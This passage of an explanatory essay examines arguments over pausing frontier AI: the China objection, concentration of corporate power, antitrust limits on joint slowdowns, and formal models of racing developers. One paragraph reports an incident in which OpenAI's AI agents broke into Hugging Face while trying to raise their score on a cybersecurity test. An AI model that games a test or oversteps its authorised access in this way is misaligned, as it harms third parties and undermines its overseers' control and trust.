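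The final rules took effect in mid-2023. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, a company must register its model with the government and test it before public release. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". The company must also screen its training data in a similar way. At first, some companies waited several months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

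A delay of several months is about as long as the pause that Schmidt thought China would exploit. Beijing was therefore willing to slow its own companies for a reason it considered good enough. But its main reason was control of information, and the rules delayed public release, whereas the letter's signatories wanted developers to stop training. A Chinese company waiting for approval could keep training its next model, so the rules were poor evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on training or let foreigners verify it.

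Meyer thought the rules would seriously hold back China's large technology firms, and Toner and her co-authors thought the draft could be a real obstacle. Sheehan points out that China largely caught up with the United States while the rules were in force, though he doesn't think they caused this. He gives more weight to China's researchers and the engineering resources of its large companies. Both the people who expected regulation to hold China back and those who expected it to make a country fall behind in the race were therefore too confident.

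### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an accident

The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes. He argued that China saw AI as a means of authoritarian control over its population and intended to spread that use worldwide. At the April hearing, Rounds likewise called falling behind "the greater risk". China required its generative models to display socialist characteristics, and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, thought it would be "highly problematic" if such models became the world's standard. Senator Chris Coons raised a similar concern at the May hearing.

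Sankar took the Chinese rules as a reason to fear a Chinese lead, while Meyer took the same rules as a reason to think a lead was less likely, and both could be right.

The Future of Life Institute answered that nobody "wins" by launching, or even developing, a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. This reply is sound if the main danger is loss of control, because a system that no one can control harms people whichever country built it. But the two sides disagreed about AI's dangers at least as much as about China. Andreessen did not believe AI would escape control, and compared it to a toaster, which will not decide to burn the house down. Castro said there was "no evidence" that large language models posed an unprecedented existential risk. For anyone who agrees with them, a pause prevents very little, and even a small gain for China is reason enough to reject it.

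The institute's reply is a strong argument for stopping all developers, but a much weaker one for stopping only the Americans. If an uncontrollable system would kill everyone regardless of who built it, and Chinese developers continued until they built one, an American pause would only have delayed the disaster.

### Who would write the rules

Josh Lospinoso, whose company Shift5 works on the security of military vehicles and weapons, told Rounds that a pause would mean "ceding or abdicating leadership on ethics and norms". Matheny also wanted democracies to lead on standards and doubted they could use a pause to do so. The reasoning seems to be that countries that adopt the leader's products also adopt the assumptions built into them.

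A country can also gain influence by having rules that others want to copy. In July, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) described Beijing as "leading the way" in AI regulation. Toner and her co-authors thought that regulation was where the United States most risked falling behind, because China had binding rules, the European Union was about to have them, and Washington had only voluntary frameworks. Matheny partly agreed, saying that keeping the lead required guardrails and that America's allies were looking to it for guidance. The objection is therefore a better argument against a six-month pause than against regulation, which the signatories had also asked for. The organisers also wanted China involved in setting the rules, and Aguirre told Axios that it was "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role at Britain's AI summit that November.

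### The premises, and an example with invented numbers

For the China objection to defeat a proposed pause, all of the following have to be true:

1. The pause binds American developers but not Chinese ones.
2. Chinese developers keep advancing while the Americans wait.
3. The pause is long enough, compared with the American lead, to make a Chinese lead noticeably more likely.
4. China's gain lasts until AI becomes powerful enough for the lead to matter.
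5. The expected harm from this is greater than the expected harm from the accidents that the pause prevents.

Most of the people quoted above argued for the first two and took the others for granted. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on American AI policy, separates the questions more carefully. It treats the likelihood that the United States keeps its lead as its own variable, and concludes that both the lead and the risks seemed large enough to justify guardrails, even if the guardrails slowed innovation.

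A simple calculation shows how the premises interact. Let *a* be the number of percentage points by which a pause lowers the chance of an AI disaster. Let *q* be the number of points by which it raises the chance that China leads when the most powerful systems arrive. Let *h* be the harm of a Chinese lead as a fraction of the harm of the disaster. A pause then does more good than harm if

*a* > *q* × *h*.

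The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the United States is 18 months ahead of China and pauses alone for six months. Its lead shrinks to 12 months, and the chance that China leads at the decisive time rises from 10 to 15 percent, so *q* is 5 points. Safety work during the pause cuts the chance of a disaster from 10 to 8 percent, so *a* is 2 points. A Chinese lead would be a fifth as bad as the disaster, so *h* is 0.2. The expected harm from the pause is *q* × *h*, or 1 point, and the benefit is *a*, or 2 points. The table shows variations of this case.

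| Case | Lead (months) | Pause (months) | *a* | *q* | *h* | *q* × *h* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | Pause |
| Shorter lead | 3 | 6 | 2 | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | Continue |
| Longer pause | 18 | 12 | 3 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | Continue |
| Pause that achieves little | 18 | 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | Continue |
| Much worse Chinese lead | 18 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | Continue |
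| Shorter lead, but a pause that prevents more accidents | 3 | 6 | 8 | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | Pause |
| China pauses too | 18 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Pause |

With the other numbers in the starting case held fixed, the verdict reverses if *h* rises above 0.4, *a* falls below 1, or *q* rises above 10. Andreessen would have put *h* very high and *a* near zero, while many signatories would have done the opposite, so they could have disagreed about the pause even if they agreed on every fact about Chinese AI.

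*a* must also include accidents in China. If Chinese developers continue and are as careless as American ones, an American pause prevents only some of the accidents. If they are more careless and the pause puts them in the lead, *a* could be negative. If China pauses too, *q* falls to zero, and the pause is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk at all and its other drawbacks, such as delayed medicines, are small.

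In 2023 the weakest number for the letter's side was probably *a*. Sankar asked the April hearing what would be different "in five months and 29 days". The signatories had listed things to do in that time, but the institute conceded that new regulators and the rest of its programme would take longer than six months. If a pause achieves nothing, even a very small benefit to China makes it a bad idea.

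### A pause by one country and a pause by all

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but nobody defended the letter's simple six-month pause. Most thought it would be useless because developers would need more than six months to prepare for training their next large models anyway. Some also feared a "compute overhang", in which chips would keep improving during a pause and developers could make a sudden jump once it ended. Researchers would then have less time to find faults than if progress were gradual.

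Participants on both sides distinguished a pause by one or a few countries from an international pause. Nora Belrose, who opposed pausing, wrote that if some countries stayed out, the least cautious researchers might move there or work remotely for companies there. Those countries' governments might court investment while they had the chance. As they caught up, political pressure might force the pausing countries to resume, perhaps abruptly. Another participant, Zach Stein-Perlman, worried less about Chinese values or carelessness than about having more developers at the frontier, because a few friendly companies in one country could coordinate more easily near the end of a race.

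Supporters answered mainly by changing the proposal. David Manheim wanted a regulator that would approve small models quickly and examine frontier models closely, with chip restrictions for countries that neither cooperated nor set up their own regulators. Others suggested that the leading developer should wait until just before AI became dangerous and then stop for slightly less time than its lead. With a two-year lead, it could spend almost two years on safety and still finish first. In the calculation above, this plan makes *a* as large as possible while *q* stays small, and it doesn't require China's agreement. But somebody must know how long the lead is and when the danger is about to begin. The Chinese researchers' estimate of the gap, "two or three years, perhaps even more", was too imprecise for this plan.

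An international pause would avoid most of these problems if governments could agree on one and enforce it. Belrose thought that most treaties of this kind fail and that one strong enough to succeed would involve some degree of global tyranny. Manheim replied that most treaties do some good without achieving everything, and cited the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. Gerald Monroe pointed to nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. His argument persuaded one supporter of a moratorium that it would be harder to achieve than the supporter had claimed. Matthew Barnett added that a long ban could have no exceptions, since stopping AI in the United States would be useless if a company could train the same model in Switzerland.

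These obstacles would probably make negotiations difficult, but they don't justify refusing to negotiate. The United States could open talks and sign an agreement only if China and enough other countries did too. Until then, negotiating would not set back its developers. Rounds allowed for this possibility in March 2023, when he said he would be worried "unless" China showed evidence that it would do the same.

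## The view that concentrated power is the larger danger

Some of the pause letter's harshest critics also wanted to restrain the companies it addressed. They thought a few firms held too much power over AI and answered for too little of the harm it did. But they rejected the idea that these firms were racing towards machines that nobody could control.

### Present harms and "powerful digital minds"

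The letter's organisers had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the costs of large language models. The title reflects the view that such a model strings words together by probability, as a parrot might, without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

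In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted the public from what companies were already doing. They argued that companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that "profit a handful of entities", that the companies' tools were filling the internet with synthetic media, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. Such talk, they said, also made the machine seem responsible for harm when its builders were responsible.

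Gebru and colleagues accepted there was a race, but called it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

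Mitchell, by then at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, added that the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. The donor's interests are a reason to check the letter's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

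The critics had good evidence of present harms, but their dismissal of future ones as "imaginary" now looks mistaken. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. The agents did serious harm that nobody had asked for, though this was far from a loss of control over civilisation. The incident also supports the critics' point about responsibility, since another company had to deal with the results of OpenAI's test.

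### Where the companies' power comes from

In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, published a fuller version of the critique. Several of its members had just advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American agencies that enforce competition law. The institute called the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry the "core problem" with AI, and traced it to advantages in data, computing and politics.

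Large firms collect more data about people's behaviour than anyone else, and they buy other companies to get more. They also own the data centres. AI start-ups were therefore "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", renting servers from these firms and competing to be bought by them. Microsoft had already threatened to restrict access to Bing's search data for customers who used it to build rival chatbots. Dependence on a few suppliers also creates a danger unrelated to how capable AI is. In 2017, a typing error at Amazon's cloud business caused an outage that disrupted several hospital systems.

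The political advantage came from the rivalry with China. The AI Now Institute argued that politicians had begun to equate the success of a few companies with that of the United States, and so to see AI firms as assets that the state should support and "never" restrain. It warned officials about "AI race" rhetoric in debates over competition and privacy. This is a fair objection to anyone who cites China to oppose every rule, but it leaves open how much a particular rule would help Chinese developers.

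The economics of large models also favour big firms. Training is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $100 million, a firm must recover $100 from each of a million customers but only $1 from each of a hundred million, so the firm with the most customers can charge less and still pay for its next model.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a more cautious view in September 2023, after consulting more than 70 developers, businesses, consumer groups, academics and others. Its *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers* describes large benefits if competition works well, including lower prices and new challengers to established firms. It also warns that if competition is weak, a few firms could entrench their position and charge high prices for inferior products. The CMA proposed seven principles, including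 continuing access to key inputs, freedom to switch between models, and no anti-competitive bundling. Its review excluded security and online safety, so it took no position on whether AI might escape control.

The CMA later became more worried. It found that six companies, including Microsoft, Google and the chip designer Nvidia, were linked to the industry through more than 90 partnerships and investments, according to ITPro's *UK competition watchdog says it has “very real concerns”*. Such deals can give a company influence without a takeover. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* reports that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 gave it privileged access to OpenAI's models and a chance to steer OpenAI's work. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes a class action that ChatGPT users brought in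 October 2025 over a related arrangement, which made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. They alleged that the arrangement had restricted OpenAI's computing supply, raised subscription prices and made the product worse.

The barnacle comparison was about half right. OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on larger firms for servers, but nobody has bought them.

### What the critics wanted instead of a pause

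The AI Now Institute wanted stronger competition law, tougher merger reviews and strict limits on collecting personal data, which would make some AI systems impossible to build. It also wanted to make companies prove that they were not doing harm, as makers of food and medicines must, rather than leave the public to prove that they were. A company might have to show that a model was fit for release before releasing it.

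That last demand resembles the pause letter's, whose signatories wanted developers to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's organisers also shared some of the worry about power, and Gebru and colleagues endorsed their statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". A strict test before release could slow developers down more, and for longer, than a six-month pause.

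The two groups disagreed more about auditing. The signatories relied on outside auditors, while the AI Now Institute thought audits let companies avoid stronger measures. It cited Washington state, where many campaigners wanted to ban the police from using facial recognition. The state instead passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that required audits and consultation. The example shows that a company can use audits to prevent a ban, though this would be much harder if the auditor had the authority to stop a release.

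### The 2023 case for open models

Other critics of concentration wanted developers to publish their models. At the end of March 2023, LAION, a German non-profit that had assembled the images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, launched a petition for a publicly funded international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. The laboratory would have at least 100,000 AI chips, and it would train large open models and study their safety.

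On 31 October, the day before Britain's AI safety summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on openness and safety. The signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain. They argued that published models let independent researchers look for faults, let the public hold developers to account, and make it cheaper for new companies to enter the market. They accepted that open models carried risks but said closed ones did too. They also warned governments that hurried regulation could concentrate power further. The CMA was milder, asking for a lasting mixture of open and closed models.

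The case for inspection is strong but limited. A researcher who has a model's parameters can run any test on it without the developer's permission, and can repeat the test after the developer has replaced the model. But the parameters don't reveal what data the developer used. The AI Now Institute complained that companies also called models "open" when outsiders could use them only through a paid online service and the companies kept both the model and its training data secret.

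The AI Now Institute also doubted that openness would do much to reduce concentrated power, because only very rich companies could afford to train the models. An industry group led by the Software Alliance had argued in 2022 that making developers of general-purpose AI liable for harm would hurt open-source projects in Europe. Its example was an individual programmer who published a document-reading tool, although large companies would have benefited most from an exemption from liability. Meta, which employed LeCun, likewise had a commercial reason to favour open models, because they weakened rivals that sold access to closed ones.

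Since then, cheap and capable open models have given customers more choice than the AI Now Institute expected. But large Chinese firms are now prominent makers of these models, so power has spread more to other big companies and a second country than to small developers.

Openness makes a pause harder to enforce. A company can withdraw a faulty online service within hours, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can retrain that model to remove its safeguards. If models become dangerous enough, a single mistaken release could be irreversible. The argument for openness is therefore much stronger for models whose worst likely misuse is bearable than for those that could help someone make a biological weapon.

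### Why a remedy for one danger can worsen the other

If OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to merge, a person worried about the race might welcome it, because two close rivals would no longer need to hurry to beat each other, while a person worried about power would want to block it. If a court instead split Google's AI laboratory into two competing companies, the person worried about power might be pleased. The person worried about the race might be alarmed, since in some formal models additional developers make a race more dangerous.

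People who consider the race to deploy the larger danger reply that a few large developers are easier to regulate because officials have fewer companies to inspect, and that each company has more money for security. They also argue that if a system can't be controlled, it matters little how widely ownership of its developer is spread.

People who put power first reply that large companies are better able to shape the rules that officials enforce. These companies can afford lobbyists, employ many of the people who understand the technology, and threaten to move elsewhere. The Washington state law is one result. Concentration also hasn't ended the race so far, and even a monopoly would leave the hazard externality in place, as a merger of the two minibus firms would.

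Reducing concentrated power can worsen the race to deploy, but this conflict is narrower than it first appears because many measures against concentrated power don't create new frontier developers. A regulator can limit the collection of personal data, end an exclusive cloud contract or forbid Microsoft to withhold search data from rivals. These measures can still affect the race, since ending the contract might speed up a developer that gains more computing power. A common safety rule, enforced by an independent regulator, would reduce the danger from racing whether there were three developers or ten, although ten would be more expensive to supervise.

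### Whether companies may lawfully agree to slow down

Competition law also makes it harder for rivals to end a race by agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds regardless of the justification, such as agreements between rivals to limit output. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause might count as an agreement of this kind.

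Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defence. An American engineers' society banned competitive bidding among its members because, it argued, price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

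The risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. The table compares several versions of the scheme with a pause ordered by law.

| Arrangement | What binds the developers | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
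|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure only | Low |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses | Separate contracts | Easier to defend, but still resembles a joint restraint |
| All sign an agreement to pause | A shared contract | High, as courts might condemn it outright |
| Congress orders a stop at a stated capability | A statute | Largely removed |

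A firm commitment, notice to the other companies, verification and penalties for cheating would all make a pause more likely to hold. They would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

By contrast, Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts some of them. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines cooperation on AI under this article. To qualify for an exemption, companies must show, among other things, that an agreement improves products or promotes technical progress and that consumers share the benefit. A pause meant to prevent accidents would not fit that test well, because its main purpose is to delay a product.

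### The dispute over an exemption in 2025 and 2026

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already warned that fear of competition law could deter much milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Just Security noted that the two federal agencies had added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) proposed protecting research collaborations between firms with up to 25 percent of a market. A pause among all the leading developers would probably exceed that limit.

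Rivals were already cooperating where they shared commercial interests. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Anthropic then went further than any of the developers' leaders had in 2023. In an essay, discussed by Felstead, on AI systems that design their own successors, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In June, Bob Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed a law that would allow such an agreement. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let companies jointly delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if they did so solely to reduce listed dangers, including loss of human control. They would have to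 notify the Attorney General and the FTC beforehand and, if sued, prove their good faith. The agencies could ask a court to stop an agreement they considered anti-competitive. But the notices would be secret, so the public might not learn that its main AI suppliers had agreed to hold back a product.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several developers signed a letter asking for help with a coordinated slowdown. That month, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a narrower bill, which Google supported, and presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill would protect companies that share information about threats and coordinate their defences, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The senators' summary covers joint responses to a loss of control but doesn't mention agreements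 to delay training or release. Rivalry with China, a common argument against a pause in 2023, had become an argument for letting American developers cooperate. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September lawsuit that accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The accusation alone doesn't show that the companies had agreed to anything, but it shows that talk of a slowdown can get them sued.

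By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could let the leaders spend less on research while keeping their customers. But asking for both regulation and an exemption is consistent if a company fears that regulation will come too late.

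Companies may also need less antitrust relief than they asked for. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted the agencies to issue guidance or review particular proposals in advance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anti-competitive standards. But advance review often takes months, which Just Security considers too slow for urgent work on AI.

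Another of the Chamber's experts argued that developers' incentives were too poor for the public to rely on their cooperation, and wanted government to regulate frontier models before they did harm. Felstead also considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal order to stop are not conspiring with one another, but thinks one is unlikely in the near term. A statute would also answer part of the objection about power, since elected lawmakers would decide when development had to stop, though companies would still lobby over where to set the limit.

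## Whether fewer developers would mean a safer race: the formal models

A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would reassure people who fear the race only if having fewer developers led to less risk-taking. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this question. Each model specifies the players, their choices, and what they gain or lose. The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, like those of the two speeding minibus firms, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

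Formal models can show which assumptions make a race more dangerous and how much the danger depends on the number of developers, but they can't measure how dangerous AI is.

### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that several later ones build on. Developers race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

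A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". If *e* is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters most, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a developer's score.

Suppose two developers don't know how capable they are, and μ and *e* both equal 1. If both choose the same safety level *s* and one then lowers its own by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Each extra win is worth *s*, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × ½. Cutting safety is therefore a net gain as long as *s* is above ½, and both developers stop at ½. The chance of disaster is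 then 50 percent, and each developer's expected payoff is ¼. If both had chosen total safety, there would have been no disaster and each one's expected payoff would have been ½.

With *n* developers, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More developers make the race more dangerous because each would win only one time in *n* without cutting safety. Cutting safety therefore puts fewer of a developer's own wins at risk, but raises its chance of winning by as much as it would in a smaller race. With five developers, safety falls to one fifth and the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent.

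Knowledge changes the result. A developer that knows only its own capability takes more care the more capable it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, because a rival that is further behind no longer finds it worthwhile to catch up by cutting corners. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster, in percent:

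| μ | *e* | Developers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

In every row, ignorance is at least as safe as any other condition. Going from two developers to five usually raises the risk, but the last two rows contain an exception. When skill matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own capability, only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless recommend encouraging groups to merge, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

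The model makes some extreme assumptions: developers choose once and can't respond to one another, the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

### When it helps to know a rival's strength

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, two states compete and luck also affects the result. A parameter *m*, called decisiveness, measures how much a lead counts. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. If *m* is 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 percent of the time, and one whose score is 0.5 higher wins about 95 percent of the time.

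Public knowledge has two opposite effects in this model. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is larger only in a very decisive race. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. In a less decisive race, luck can easily reverse the outcome, so even close rivals gain little by cutting safety.

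Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed that race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this and their other cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

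They also consider the case where the loser can cause a disaster too, which is more realistic for AI because several companies release powerful models. Each state then does less for safety, since its own precautions protect it less and part of the benefit goes to its rival. If neither state knows its capability, *e* is 0.9, and both states count equally towards overall safety, the safety level falls by 45 percent in their formula, provided it was below the maximum before.

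### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more a firm spends on speed, the more likely it is to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of those resources goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

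They also find a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching general intelligence turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. To see how this can happen, take some invented numbers. Suppose the winner gains 10 if all goes well, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40 percent. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If nobody raced, every firm would have 0. But a firm that stays out while others race still faces the same risk of catastrophe, and can expect −8. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it can expect −5, so it does better by joining.

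Dziuda gives the same reason in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work: "Because other firms are racing." The result offers an explanation of why leaders who warn of extinction keep building, without assuming that they are overconfident or deceiving themselves. Häggström had tried to explain this behavior through psychology. The result also gives such leaders an honest reason to ask for regulation, since a rule for everyone would let them escape a race that they expect will leave them worse off.

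More resources for each firm always bring general intelligence sooner. Extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, but they raise it when the number of firms is above the critical number. A likely reason for the lower risk is that a firm that expects to gain from general intelligence wants to survive to enjoy it, so it spends part of any extra money on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry of two or three firms. Whether today's three leading companies are above or below the critical number presumably depends on the size of the prize and of the danger, and nobody can measure either with confidence.

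*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. This region is larger when the catastrophe is worse. In a race where the winner takes everything and all share the danger, a firm that waits gives up the prize but is still exposed to the catastrophe.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) suggests that a company more worried about catastrophe may not behave more carefully than its rivals. In its model, players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology that they will later use against one another, and tighter restrictions make the technology both safer and weaker. Whenever each player settles on one definite level of restriction, all choose the same level, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others do.

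### What a month's delay must save

These models show whether risk rises or falls. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the change. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each developer spends a fixed 5 percent of its compute on safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A slower developer reaches each level of capability later, when it has learned more about safety.

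Hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, and cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership.

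A developer accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*).

Gan calls this amount the hurdle. *N* is the number of developers. The monthly discount rate, *r*, is how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later, and Gan sets it at 0.25 percent. The contest sensitivity, κ, is how much a head start helps a developer win the prize. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Π is three times *B*.

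The formula follows from what a developer loses and gains by waiting. If it delays by a month, it loses *r* because its rewards come later, and it loses some of its chance of the prize, worth κ(*N* − 1)/*N* × Π/(Π + *NB*). It gains a reduction in the danger from its own models, but those models cause only one *N*th of the industry's danger, so the hazard saved at a single developer must be *N* times as large to justify the wait. Multiplying both losses by *N* gives the hurdle.

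For two developers, *Nr* is 0.5 percent. The prize is 3/5 of the industry's total value, so the second term is 7.5 × 1 × 3/5, or 4.5 percent, and the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month. For three developers, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6, or about 8.3 percent. For four, it is 1.0 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7, or about 10.6 percent. Under a common rule, all developers arrive together, so no developer loses the prize by delaying, and a delay lowers the whole industry's danger. The hurdle is then only *r*.

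| | Hurdle (percent a month) | Compute spent on capability (percent) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Three developers | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The 75 percent risk for three developers is an input. Gan took it, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He also assumed that three racing developers would spend half of their compute on capability research, and chose κ so that the model would give 75 percent. The table therefore shows how the risk of catastrophe would change with the number of developers if the 75 percent figure were right, but it is not evidence for that figure.

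Gan repeats the calculation with a starting risk of 25 percent. The hurdle for three developers falls to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, though these estimates aren't conditional on such a fast takeoff. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three developers choose the assumed speed, so the model can't represent such a race.

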